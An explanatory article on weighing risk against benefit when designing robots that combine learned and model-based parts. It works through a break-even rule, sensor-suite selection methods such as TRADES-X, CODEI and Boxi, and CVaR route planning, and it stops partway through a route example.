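# Weighing Risk Against Benefit in the Design of Robots That Combine Learned and Model-Based Parts

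## Partly learned robots and the decision their designers face

An autonomous robot uses readings from its own sensors to move without a person steering it. Examples include self-driving taxis and the four-legged robots that have begun to patrol oil refineries. Such robots are still a minority. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that about five million industrial robots are in use worldwide and that most deployed robots repeat a single job, such as spray-painting cars.

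A painting robot can follow the same stored path all day because nothing around it changes. A robot that crosses a yard full of parked vans and walking people needs software for scenes that nobody listed in advance. Engineers can derive a part of that software from explicit equations, geometry or logic, which makes it model-based, or fit its behaviour to examples, which makes it learned (or data-driven). The usual learned part is a neural network, a very large formula whose numbers a training program adjusts until the outputs match the examples. Most autonomous robots contain both kinds of part. In *IDDMBSE*, a proposed engineering method for such robots, Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026) call this mixture the robots' defining feature. They complain that industry still adds the learned parts as black boxes and works out the safety argument afterwards.

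Every partly learned robot that does useful work will sometimes fail. Leaving it on its charger would keep it from hitting anyone, but it would then do no work. Its designer therefore needs a way to decide how much failure to accept for the sake of the work it does.

### From sensor reading to wheel motion

A wheeled ground robot carrying a box across a rough yard uses a chain of software, called its autonomy stack, to turn sensor readings into motion. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (Iberraken and Adouane, 2023), a survey of self-driving designs, describes the version most common in industry, which splits the job into perception, localisation, planning, decision-making and control.

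At the start of the chain, a laser scanner measures the distance to whatever its beam hits, and a camera captures a grid of coloured pixels. Fixed formulas convert both into standard units and a common frame of reference, so nothing up to this point is learned.

Perception comes next, and it is usually learned. A neural network takes the camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label ("person", "crate") and a score. Engineers train this part on data because nobody can write down equations for what a person looks like from every angle in every light. Iberraken and Adouane give the general rule that designers turn to data when a model of the system is missing or hard to build and past measurements are plentiful.

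Localisation, which means estimating the robot's position, is usually model-based. A common tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts the robot's new position from the equations of motion and calculates what the sensors should read there. It then compares these predicted readings with the actual ones and shifts the position estimate to reduce the difference. The size of the shift depends on how much error the engineers have assumed in the motion and the sensors.

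The planner then generates many candidate paths. A purely geometric collision checker rejects any path on which the robot's outline would overlap one of the boxes from perception, and the planner keeps the best-scoring path that remains. This step, too, is usually model-based.

Control turns the path into wheel speeds. The model is simple for a robot that steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. If, to follow the path, the robot needs forward speed v and turning rate ω, and its wheels are a distance w apart, the left wheels must run at v − ωw/2 and the right wheels at v + ωw/2. The robot's movement changes what the camera sees, and the chain starts again. Engineers call this running in closed loop.

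Where designers split a robot into learned and model-based parts is a convention, and some have drawn the line elsewhere. Stanley, the Stanford car that won the 2005 driverless race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, kept a conventional layered design but used machine learning inside many of its modules. At the other extreme, Iberraken and Adouane describe end-to-end systems such as NVIDIA's PilotNet, in which one network maps front-camera pixels straight to steering commands. Humanoid robots are also moving towards learned control. Many use one learned model to write a high-level plan and another to turn it into low-level commands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). In these robots, even the steps that are model-based on the ground robot are largely learned.

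### How each kind of part fails

Suppose a grey crate lies in grey mud and the detector misses it. The network returns a list of boxes without the crate, in the same form as the list for an empty yard and with no error code. The scores attached to the boxes don't help, because a missed object has no box. The planner treats the ground as clear and sends the robot through it. Baras and colleagues write, "Learned perception fails silently," and they count a box in the wrong place as the same sort of danger as a missing one, since both lead to an unsafe plan.

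Such misses become more likely under distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in the training examples. For instance, a robot may operate at dusk after training only on pictures taken at noon. Engineers who discover a miss have trouble finding the reason for it, because that reason is spread over millions of fitted numbers. Iberraken and Adouane see this black-box problem as the main reason that the safety of learned systems is hard to guarantee.

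A model fails where its assumptions do not hold. The wheel-speed formula above assumes that the wheels grip. On a wet slope they spin, the robot slides, and its real path differs from the computed one. The collision checker assumes that the boxes are right and, in the simplest planners, that obstacles stay where they are. The Kalman filter, in its basic form, assumes that errors are random and scatter around zero, so a scanner knocked a few degrees out of line will pull the position estimate steadily off course. Iberraken and Adouane list modelling errors, simplifications and linearisation (replacing a curved relation with a straight one) among the main reasons autonomous vehicles are hard to validate.

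The advantage of a model is that engineers can write down its assumptions and often test them while the robot runs. For example, a program can compare the distance the wheels should have covered with the distance the laser scanner measured, and raise an alarm when the two disagree. There is no equally simple way to check whether a network has missed something. But the advantage is easy to overrate, because a model-based part that relies on a learned part's output inherits its mistakes. A collision checker can be proved correct and still approve a path through the unseen crate, because the proof covers only the boxes the network draws around objects, and it drew none around the crate.

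Leaving learning out has drawbacks too. In 2013 Daimler and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology sent an automated Mercedes along the route of the first long car journey, about 100 kilometres through villages and cities, using optimisation-based planning and conventional controllers. The team judged that it drove far worse than an attentive human. They thought it mainly lacked the ability to interpret traffic scenes and predict what other road users would do, tasks that learned parts have since taken over.

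### A break-even rule

Learned and model-based parts will both fail at some rate, so the designer has to weigh those failures against the robot's benefits. Engineers use "risk" here to mean the possible harms or losses from the robot's failures, along with the probability and size of each. The benefit of autonomy, which some engineers call opportunity, is whatever people gain when the robot acts on its own, such as saved labour, more ground covered, or workers kept away from danger.

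The simplest comparison is between a robot and a person doing the same task. Suppose success is worth b, and failure causes a further loss c on top of the lost b. The person's labour costs h. The robot fails with probability p and the person with probability q.

With the robot, the task succeeds with probability 1 − p and yields b, and it fails with probability p and costs c. The expected value is

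(1 − p)b − pc = b − p(b + c).

With the person it is the same expression with q in place of p, less the wage:

b − q(b + c) − h.

The robot comes out ahead when the first quantity is larger than the second. The b on each side cancels, and what remains is

**h > (p − q)(b + c).**

The left side is the labour saved. The right side is the extra chance of failure multiplied by the total loss from a failure, which includes both the value of the task and the damage. If the robot fails no more often than the person, the right side is zero or negative and autonomy is worthwhile at any wage. If the robot has running costs, the designer first subtracts them from h.

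The rule can be applied to a recent factory trial. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. The company tried it in Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. One learned model tracked the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands to pick loose metal brackets out of bins and place them in designated containers. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports a 96% success rate. The project is still a proof of concept.

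So p is 0.04. If the person never fails, q is zero, and the rule becomes h > 0.04(b + c), or b + c < 25h. Everything at stake in one task must then be worth less than 25 times the labour saved. If people fumble 1% of brackets, the limit rises to about 33h.

Whether a failure costs less than that ceiling depends almost entirely on what happens after a bracket falls. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that a worker costs €36 an hour and takes ten seconds per bracket, so that h is 10 cents and the ceiling is €2.50. If a colleague can pick the bracket up in half a minute, the failure costs 30 cents, well below the ceiling. But O'Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, argues that on a car line a dropped bracket halts the station and backs up everything behind it. If such a stop costs €1,000, the robot's failures cost far more than it saves. To break even,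 it would have to fail no more than once in 10,000 picks; it now fails once in 25. That agrees with O'Shei's yardstick for production managers, which is thousands of consecutive cycles without an unhandled error. At a 96% success rate, if failures are independent, the robot has less than a 2% chance of completing even a hundred picks in a row.

The b, c and h in the rule also have to refer to the same unit as p, because the success rate per bracket can be very different from the rate per finished container. If a container holds ten brackets and each pick succeeds 96% of the time, only about two containers in three are filled correctly.

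A robot's failure rate also varies by task. For Gemini Robotics 2, the model's predecessor from July 2026, Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists company figures for one pair of robot hands, with success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 36% for screwing one in and 32% for a job with a dustpan. Compared with a person who never fails, the rule would allow the robot to put 12.5 times h at stake when unscrewing a bulb, but only about 1.6 times h when screwing one in. Version 2.5 has since raised success rates by 30% to 100% over earlier baselines, depending on the task, but these gains are relative, so a task that worked a third of the time would still fail a third of the time after its success rate doubled.

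### Failures that somebody catches

The derivation treats every failure as final, but often a person steps in. A human intervention is an occasion when a person must take over from, correct or rescue the robot. It has a cost, m, but it saves the task, so m replaces b + c for that occasion.

An intervention needs somebody to notice that one is due, and this is where silent failure starts to cost money. Let s be the share of failures that nobody notices in time. With a person who never fails as the alternative, autonomy now pays when

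h > p[s(b + c) + (1 − s)m].

On the bracket line, let h be 10 cents, an intervention cost 30 cents and a line stop cost €1,000. A robot with the same 4% failure rate can now break even if no more than about one in 450 of its failures goes unnoticed. The designer can therefore make the robot worth having by reducing either its failures or the number that go unnoticed, and for a learned part the second may be cheaper. But if catching the failures takes a worker who watches all day, the factory saves no labour.

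### What the rule leaves out

The rule has a single c, as though all failures were alike. In fact a robot that drops brackets may also, very rarely, swing an arm into somebody's head. The repair is to split failures into kinds, each with its own probabilities and cost, and add them up:

h > Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(b + cᵢ).

An accident that happens once in a million picks and costs €5 million adds €5 to the expected cost of every pick, which is fifty times the labour cost saved. A trial of a few hundred picks would almost certainly not include such an accident, so a high success rate is little evidence of the expected cost of accidents, which may decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Even when accidents are included, an average treats one ruinous loss as equal to a great many trivial ones. Designers who reject that can use a measure such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost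 over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

Rachman and colleagues make a related point with a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. At 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes. Although p is the same in both settings, they write that these mistakes could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

The factory owner collects b and saves h, but part of c can fall on a visitor who walks past the robot and gains nothing from it. An owner who counts only the company's own costs will therefore find autonomy worthwhile more often than it is for everyone taken together. Even a total that includes everyone can be positive while one person is worse off without having been asked. A rule based only on totals allows this, which is one reason safety standards and laws set separate limits on the risk to such people.

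The robot itself can provide some protection for bystanders, but how much depends on the kind of part that provides it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that detect a person entering the work area and are designed to stop, but warns that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A designer therefore cannot assume it will prevent all injuries.

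Finally, nobody knows p. The 96% is an observed success rate, and 凤凰网's Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the task or the pace of the line. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 0.5% to about 14%, and the ceiling on b + c would lie anywhere between 7 and 200 times h. For one isolated task this hardly matters, since the expected value depends only on the average of the plausible values of p. But a factory repeats the task many times, and if the true failure rate is 14%, it is 14% on every pick, so the uncertainty about p does not average out.

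The rule is still useful because it shows designers which numbers they need to find and lets them reject some proposals immediately. If a robot fails the test with a generous estimate of p and only everyday costs included in c, it will also fail when rare accidents are included.

### When autonomy lowers risk

So far the robot has been the dangerous option and the person the safe one. For some work it is the other way round. Inspecting a refinery means walking among hot pipes and flammable gas, and the person who does it runs a risk even on the days when the inspection goes perfectly. Call the expected harm to that person d. Sending a robot saves d as well as the wage, and the rule becomes

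h + d > (p − q)(b + c).

Suppose an inspection round costs €20 in wages and carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of an injury that the company values at €3 million. Then d is €30, more than the wage. If the robot fails 4% of the time and a person never does, the ceiling on b + c rises from €500 to €1,250. A robot that fails more often than the worker it replaces can still reduce injuries if its failures mostly damage the robot itself.

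That condition needs checking. Google has taught its Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 model to read gauges and sight glasses (small windows that show a liquid's level), an ability developed through work with the robot maker Boston Dynamics. An inspection robot that misreads a gauge gives no sign of the error, so a leak may go unnoticed and harm the very workers the robot was meant to protect. In that case c is large and can cancel out the saving in d.

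Sometimes nobody would do the job if the robot didn't. For example, no company will pay a person to inspect the same pipes every hour of the night. The robot then has to be better than leaving the job undone, not better than a worker. It meets that standard when b − p(b + c) is positive, or p < b/(b + c). At a 4% failure rate, this means a failure must cost less than 24 times what the task is worth.

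### Choosing among many designs

The rule gives a yes or no answer for one robot with one p, but a designer chooses among many possible robots and can partly control p. Anything the designer can set is a design variable, such as which sensors to mount, how much room to leave around obstacles, how fast to drive, and how high a detector's score must be before the planner responds to it. Most of these choices involve a tradeoff between safety and the amount of work the robot does. A slower robot, for example, has more time to stop but delivers fewer boxes.

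The table below describes four invented versions of the ground robot. Each delivery is worth €1, and the last two columns give the expected value of an hour's work at failure costs of €9 and €19.

| Design | Failure rate | Deliveries per hour | Value per hour, c = €9 | Value per hour, c = €19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow | 1% | 20 | €18 | €16 |
| B: medium speed | 4% | 40 | €24 | €8 |
| C: older camera | 4% | 30 | €18 | €6 |
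| D: fast | 8% | 50 | €10 | −€30 |

Design C can be ruled out on these two measures, because B fails exactly as often and delivers more. Each of the other designs gives up something on one measure to gain something on the other. A, B and D therefore form the Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one measure without becoming worse on another.

Designers can find the front by measuring only failure and output, but they need prices to pick a point on it. If a failure costs €9, B is the best of the four robots. At €19, A is best, and the fast robot loses money every hour it runs. Two teams could agree on every number in the failure and delivery columns and still build different robots, because they disagree about what a failure costs.

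In practice, the measurements take the most work. Four designs are easy to test, but ten yes-or-no choices already produce 1,024 designs, and Baras and colleagues point out that the number of simulation runs needed grows combinatorially with the number of design variables. A team that wants to find the front therefore needs a way to discard most designs before testing them.

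## Choosing sensors by calculation first and simulation second

Designers can calculate the cost and power draw of a set of sensors from data sheets, but they have to drive or simulate the robot to find out whether it can get across the yard with those sensors. A group at the University of Maryland has built a design method on this difference. Its engineers calculate whatever they can for every candidate, discard the ones that do worse on those calculations, and simulate only a handful of the rest.

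Baras and colleagues call their method Integrated Data-Driven and Model-Based Systems Engineering, or IDDMBSE. Systems engineers turn requirements ("cross the yard without help") into parts, then check that the assembled parts meet the requirements. They draw this process as a V that runs down from requirements to components and back up through tests. Many keep the plan in SysML, a diagram language in which each block represents a component and holds figures such as its price or field of view. Baras and colleagues keep the V but use data from simulations and experiments at every step, and they draw the autonomy stack in the same diagrams as the hardware. To choose between designs, they use TRADES-X to rule some out by calculation and PERFECT to simulate the rest. A third tool, VERITAS, checks the chosen design.

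Defence organisations pay for much of this research. Baras and colleagues thank the US Army Research Laboratory, the arms makers Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin (which has a professorship named after it) and the chip maker NVIDIA, whose Isaac Sim simulator they use. The university's Institute for Systems Research lists a one-year, $850,000 Army Research Laboratory contract for the project from 2023, part of a five-year agreement worth $78.2 million. The Army was interested in such methods before then. *The Whole System Trades Analysis Tool for Autonomous Ground Systems* (Henry, Waddell and DiNunzio, 2024), a paper from a 2016 symposium, describes a tool for comparing whole vehicles on performance, cost, risk and room for growth, and applies it to a self-driving equipment carrier for infantry squads.

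### How the two tools divide the work

A team using TRADES-X first sorts its requirements into those it can check by calculation, such as a price limit, and those that need an experiment, such as reaching a goal without help. The tool calculates the measures that don't need an experiment and finds the Pareto front on those alone. It then passes a few designs from the front to PERFECT, which runs the robot's software in a simulated world and measures how the robot drives. Finally, a weighted score combines the calculated and simulated measures into one ranking.

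PERFECT was built because setting up such simulations by hand is slow. Its library stores each component both as a general description (for a laser scanner, the number of beams, field of view and price) and as the settings that make it work in a particular simulator. When an engineer swaps one scanner for another in the SysML diagram, the tool writes the new launch files for ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software. A central server then distributes the experiments among several computers and collects the results. The team has also used PERFECT to compare route planners, including its own risk-averse one, RA-RRT*. Baras and colleagues admit that the link between diagram and simulator breaks easily, because the commercial SysML software offers no clean way for another program to control it.

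### From 8,192 suites to seven

The group's worked example is a choice of sensors for a ground robot. *Tradeoff Analysis using an Integrated Data-Driven and Model-Based Approach* (Damera, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides for a US Army workshop, begins with a catalogue of 13 sensors. Four are 3D lidars, laser scanners that measure distances all around the robot at several heights. Four are flat laser scanners, which measure in a single plane. Three are depth cameras, which record distance as well as colour, and two are ordinary colour cameras.

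Each of the 13 sensors is either on the robot or off it, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible suites. The team allowed at most six sensors, which leaves 4,095 suites (half the total, minus the empty suite).

The team calculated the price, memory use, power draw and coverage of each suite. Price is the sum of the sensors' prices. Coverage is the volume of space that at least one sensor can see, so a region that two sensors see counts only once. The team approximated each sensor's view by a simple shape and cut it off at the ground and the ceiling. In the 2024 count, 96 suites lay on the Pareto front for these four measures; Baras and colleagues give 92 in 2026. The team then used a greedy algorithm to pick seven suites from the front for simulation.

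### Why a greedy search works for coverage

A greedy search builds a suite one sensor at a time. In each round, it tests every remaining sensor in the catalogue alongside those already chosen and keeps the one that adds most, until it reaches a limit. The Maryland version also loosens its limits step by step, so it returns several suites of different sizes and prices.

Searches like this can go badly wrong when parts are valuable only in combination. If two sensors were useless alone and excellent together, a greedy search would never pick up the first. Coverage doesn't behave that way. Suppose a lidar already sees most of the yard. A camera pointing forwards then adds only the slivers the lidar misses, whereas on a bare robot it would have added its whole view. In symbols, write f(A) for the coverage of suite A. If every sensor in A is also in a larger suite B, then for any further sensor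 x

f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B).

This is because any space that x covers but B does not is also missing from A's coverage. Mathematicians call this property of diminishing returns submodularity. By a standard theorem, it guarantees that a greedy suite covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best suite of the same size covers. In practice, greedy suites usually come much closer to the best.

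The saving can be enormous. The Maryland group adapted its search from work by Anne Collin at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an earlier study of sensors for self-driving cars, Collin and Terán Espinoza (2019), in *Resilient Sensor Architecture Design and Tradespace Analysis for Autonomous Vehicle Localization*, counted 62 options, since most of their sensors could face any of 12 directions. Checking every set of six would take about 61 million evaluations. A greedy search needs 357, which is 62 for the first sensor, 61 for the second and so on. Their measure was how precisely the car could work out its own position and that of landmarks. On one recorded suburban drive, suites costing about $27,000 reached roughly 99% of the best score, while the top suites cost over $100,000. (The score is a logarithm, so a 1% gap in it can mean a larger gap in position error.)

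With only 13 sensors, the Maryland team had already evaluated all 4,095 suites by calculation, so it didn't need the greedy search to find its front. It used the search to choose which suites to simulate, and did not simulate the other 89 on the front.

Coverage also doesn't account for redundancy. A second lidar next to the first adds no new volume, so the formula assigns it no value. Yet if two detectors each miss 4% of obstacles, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only 0.16% of the time. To account for breakdowns, Collin and Terán Espinoza assumed that the most informative sensor fails and searched for a suite that compensates for the loss. The resulting suite added a second, cheaper lidar and dropped the radars. When the main lidar failed, this suite scored 17% higher than the one chosen without considering failures.

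### Seven designs, three goals each

Each of the seven designs had to reach three goals in the simulator, and the team counted a human intervention whenever the robot failed to reach one. The numbers in the first column are the team's labels.

| Design | Sensors | Price | Coverage (m³) | Interventions in 3 runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4234 | lidar, flat scanner, depth camera, colour camera | $15,500 | 541,802 | 0 | 0.70 |
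| 4 | depth camera only | $3,000 | 149 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 549 | one of each type | $24,000 | 936,683 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 2185 | one of each type | $19,000 | 562,462 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 512 | lidar only | $16,000 | 884,326 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 4370 | one of each type | $14,500 | 541,763 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 785 | one of each type | $22,000 | 934,174 | 2 | 0.12 |

The labels are binary codes for the 13 yes-or-no choices. Decoding them shows that designs 4234 and 2185 carry the same depth camera, but Damera and colleagues mistakenly name a different model for each. They also give the depth camera alone a success rate of 50%, although it reached two goals out of three.

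The score comes from a multi-attribute value function, a weighted average of measures that start out in different units. To reproduce it, rescale each measure so that the worst of the seven designs gets 0 and the best gets 1:

v = (x − worst) / (best − worst).

For price, the winning design's v is (24,000 − 15,500) / (24,000 − 3,000) = 0.405. Each design's score is the weighted sum of its v values divided by the sum of the weights, which is 0.99. This calculation reproduces all seven published scores. The working for the top two designs is shown below.

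| Measure | Weight | Design 4234, scaled | Points | Depth camera, scaled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.120 |
| Path length | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.59 | 0.089 |
| Completion time | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.52 | 0.078 |
| Coverage | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Price | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.097 | 1.00 | 0.240 |
| Memory | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.72 | 0.065 |
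| Power | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.017 | 1.00 | 0.060 |
| Total | 0.99 | | 0.692 | | 0.652 |

Dividing the totals by 0.99 gives 0.70 and 0.66.

### What the weights decide

A four-sensor suite that needed no interventions scored slightly higher than a single camera that costs a fifth as much. Moving about 0.037 of weight from interventions to price would reverse the order. Nobody could say on technical grounds whether the weight on interventions should be 0.24 or 0.20. Damera and colleagues acknowledge that the recommendation depends on the weights.

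The weights implicitly set a price on failure. The 0.24 for interventions covers the range from none to two in three runs, and the 0.24 for price covers a range of $21,000, so one intervention in three runs counts as much as $10,500 of hardware. That might be right for some robots, but it can't be right for all, because it ignores how long the robot will work and what a rescue costs. Suppose the depth camera needs rescuing on one run in three and the four-sensor suite never does. If a rescue costs $10, the extra $12,500 of hardware pays for itself after 3,750 runs. If it costs $1,000, 38 runs are enough. A designer who knows the cost of a rescue and how many runs the robot will make can compare the suites in money, without the weights.

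Failures also count for more than their nominal weight of 0.24. The team assigned large penalties in path length and completion time to every run that missed its goal, so one failure worsens three of the seven measures, which together hold more than half the weight. The result depends on very few runs, and the depth camera would have won if it had reached its third goal.

The rescaling also makes the gap between two suites depend on what else is on the list, because the worst design sets the zero of each scale. Removing the $24,000 and $22,000 suites, which finished third and last, lowers the worst price to $19,000. The winner then scores worse on price, and the depth camera overtakes it by 0.66 to 0.64. Removing two losers shouldn't change which design is best. Fixing the ends of each scale beforehand, say at the highest price the buyer would pay, avoids this.

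### What pruning can lose

The weights are at least visible, so anyone who disagrees with them can recompute the score. A suite discarded in the first stage cannot be rescored this way, because it has no driving record.

Design 4234, the eventual winner, was nearly deleted. Design 4370 costs $1,000 less, uses less memory and draws the same power. Design 4234 stayed on the front only because it covers 39 cubic metres more out of 541,802, a margin of 0.007%. A slightly different guess about a camera's viewing angle could have erased that margin. TRADES-X would then have deleted 4234, which finished all three runs, because of 4370, which needed rescuing in two.

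Coverage predicted driving performance poorly in this sample. The three suites that needed no help covered between 541,802 and 936,683 cubic metres. Three of the four that needed help covered almost exactly the same range. With the fourth, a lone depth camera, the robot still reached two of its goals, although the camera covered less than a three-thousandth of the winning suite's volume. Most of the volume a lidar covers is far away, so it is of little use to a robot driving ten metres to a goal.

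The flat scanners may better explain the results. Every suite with one of two flat scanners finished all its runs, while the other four suites needed seven interventions in twelve runs. A flat scanner adds almost nothing to coverage, because a single plane has hardly any volume, but it may be what the robot needs to detect an obstacle at bumper height. However, this pattern was noticed afterwards in only a few runs, and the two full suites that failed also shared a depth camera, which could equally be the cause. A team could check by simulating the same suite with only the scanner changed.

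Baras and colleagues compare their two stages to Bayesian statistics, with calculation supplying the initial beliefs and simulation updating them. The comparison makes the method look better than it is. In Bayesian reasoning, an option can recover as evidence comes in, however low its initial probability, as long as it isn't zero. Discarding a suite in effect sets its probability to zero, so simulation cannot bring it back.

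### Could the team simulate everything?

Baras and colleagues reply that they have no choice, because trustworthy simulations and field experiments are scarce for the robots and missions they care about. They argue that this scarcity rules out an exhaustive search, and that the few experiments available should be used where calculation is least informative.

For this study, the reply is weaker than it sounds. The average run took about 41 seconds, including penalties. With three goals per suite, testing all 96 suites on the front would require a little over three hours of simulated driving, and testing all 4,095 suites would require just under six days. Loading times and slow camera rendering might multiply those figures several times, but PERFECT was built to spread runs over many computers.

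The argument for pruning is stronger when a team wants to measure failure rates properly, because a thousand runs for each of the 4,095 suites would take more than five years on one computer. Even 96 suites are far too many to test on a real robot. Some pruning is therefore unavoidable, but it needn't be as severe as cutting 96 suites to seven. Simulating every suite on the front a hundred times would take four or five days on one computer at normal speed. A team could also simulate a random sample of the discarded suites. If some of them drive well, the team's formulas are measuring the wrong thing.

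### Ranking the requirements

TRADES-X also uses its formulas to show which requirements matter most. It computes how much each measure changes when a component's specification changes slightly, using automatic differentiation, a technique for getting exact derivatives from a computer program. The team did this for the 20 specifications of the winning suite.

The ranking of sensor parameters by their effect on coverage depends on the units used. The lidar's vertical field of view had the largest derivative, at 804,868, followed by the colour camera's two viewing angles, at about 57,000 and 50,000, and the lidar's range, at 15,329. But range is in metres, and the angles appear to be in radians, each of which is about 57 degrees. Converting the angles to degrees reduces the figure for the lidar's vertical view to 14,048 cubic metres per degree, which is less than the gain from one metre of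 range, so range moves from fourth place to first.

Comparing percentage changes is fairer. If the lidar has the 100-metre range and 30-degree vertical view listed in its maker's catalogue, 1% more range adds about 2.8% to coverage and 1% more angle adds about 0.8%. But even a correct ranking of the specifications would show only which ones most affect coverage, and coverage did not predict which robots got stuck. Damera and colleagues can't take derivatives through the simulated runs, so they propose estimating statistically how uncertainty in the specifications affects the driving results.

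### Starting from the planner's questions

Another way to repair the coverage measure is to count only the space that the robot needs to see. *CODEI* (Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues, 2025) does this for a self-driving car. Many planners test possible future positions by checking whether the car would hit anything if it were at a particular spot at a particular time, such as two seconds from now. CODEI records all these checks while the planner drives through simulated traffic. For each check, it works backwards to find every place where another vehicle could be now and still reach that spot in time. It drops cases that contradict what the designer already knows, such as cars driving against the direction of their lane. The sensors must cover the places that remain.

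Whether a sensor covers a place depends on measured performance. The team ran existing detection networks on real recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and estimated how often each combination of sensor and network misses a vehicle or reports one that isn't there, at various distances and angles. A place counts as covered only if the pessimistic ends of both estimates are below a threshold ε.

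Choosing the sensors then becomes an integer programme, an optimisation over yes-or-no decisions. Let xᵢ be 1 if the designer buys option i (a sensor with its network, at a given position and angle) and 0 if not, and let cᵢ be its cost. The problem is to

minimise Σ cᵢxᵢ, such that every required place has at least one chosen option that covers it,

with no more than one sensor at each mounting point. The cost is itself a weighted sum of price, mass, power and computation. With 667 options and about 250,000 constraints, a commercial solver took 75 seconds. The team repeated this for about 3,000 sets of weights, so that the buyer sees a whole front of designs where the Maryland score names one winner. Weighted sums can miss some of the front, since a good compromise lying in a dent between two extremes is never the cheapest under any weights.

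In the case study, which covered 205 urban driving scenarios, the method chose the car body, planner and computer as well as the sensors. These choices affected one another in ways that a search over sensors alone would miss. The lightest designs mostly used cameras, which usually needed the most powerful computer in the catalogue. The designs with the least computation used only lidars, whose detection networks need fewer operations. Every one of the cheapest designs included at least one lidar, although Milojevic and colleagues describe cameras as the choice for low cost. A planner that tries random positions in all directions has to check more places, so it needs more sensing. The method never chose this planner when almost any speed was acceptable, and always chose it when the car had to average 24 km/h.

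In CODEI, the judgement about risk is the choice of ε, the limit on missed detections. A lower limit leads to designs with more sensors, but the optimisation does not determine what the limit should be or how many collisions a given value implies. Nor does it weigh the harm that misses cause. The case study also has gaps that matter for a robot among people. All the objects in it were vehicles, so no design had to detect a pedestrian. The miss rates hold only for conditions like those in the recordings, and the experiments did not include driving any of the recommended designs to see whether the sensors suffice.

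### Measuring on a real robot

Calculation and simulation both depend on a model of the sensor. In *Boxi*, Frey, Tuna and colleagues (2025) instead compared real sensors. They built a seven-kilogram box holding two lidars, ten cameras and seven motion sensors costing between $5 and $12,000. They mounted it on a four-legged robot, which an expert steered through seven sites, including a warehouse, a demolished building and a mountain path. Because all the sensors recorded the same walks, the team could compare them directly, using a surveying instrument to measure the robot's true position.

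Lidar tracking was off by 3 centimetres on average, and camera tracking by 35. When a lidar was correcting the position estimate, the $5 motion sensor did nearly as well as the $12,000 one. The difference appeared only when position measurements dropped out, and then the cheap sensors' estimates drifted away within about five seconds. The expensive sensor is therefore worth considering for a robot that often loses its position fix, but hard to justify otherwise.

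Other large effects came from details that none of the Maryland measures include. Two camera set-ups lost track altogether, partly because their sensors record an image line by line, while the software treated each image as captured at a single instant. Shifting the lidar's assumed position by less than 5 millimetres hardly mattered, but an error of 2 degrees in its assumed angle made the position estimate fail. A suite with excellent calculated coverage can therefore still be useless if a sensor's mounting is measured inaccurately.

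Frey and colleagues designed the housing around the field of view stated in the camera maker's data sheet, then discovered that the figure applied to images after software had straightened them. The raw view was wider, and the housing blocked a good part of it. They also found that the lidars interfered with the satellite receiver. This interference appears only when both are in the same box, so a greedy search that adds up each sensor's separate contribution would miss it.

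In Boxi, changing a camera changed several properties at once, so the team couldn't always tell which one made the difference. The team also tuned the lidar software more carefully than the camera software. The most important limitation is that a person steered the robot. The recordings show how accurately each sensor suite located the robot, but they contain no planner decisions, so they can't be used to count failures of autonomy. The designer can use such measurements to correct the formulas in TRADES-X before it discards anything, but still needs closed-loop runs to learn how often the robot gets stuck.

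## Planning routes by their worst outcomes

Even with well-chosen sensors, a robot must choose routes many times a day without knowing how any of them will turn out. Mud may be softer than it looks, or a van may block a gate. Each route therefore has a range of possible outcomes, and the designer must decide how the planner reduces that range to a single number for comparing routes.

*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021), a survey of control methods, describes two traditional ways to rank options, by their average outcome or by their worst possible outcome. Several methods compromise between the two, and many roboticists now choose one called CVaR, which averages only the worst share of the outcomes.

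### Three routes across a yard

Suppose a delivery robot can cross its yard in three ways, each with ten equally likely crossing times. The figures are invented.

| Route | Crossing times (minutes) | Average | Worst | VaR (20%) | CVaR (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the mud | 2 (seven times), 3, 13, 20 | 5 | 20 | 3 | 16.5 |
| Along the fence | 5 (eight times), 6, 14 | 6 | 14 | 5 | 10 |
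| Paved loop | 11 (ten times) | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The mud is fastest on average. If only the total time over a year matters, the robot should take it and accept getting bogged down occasionally. But if a late delivery holds up other people, the harm from the 13- and 20-minute crossings goes beyond the robot's own lost time.

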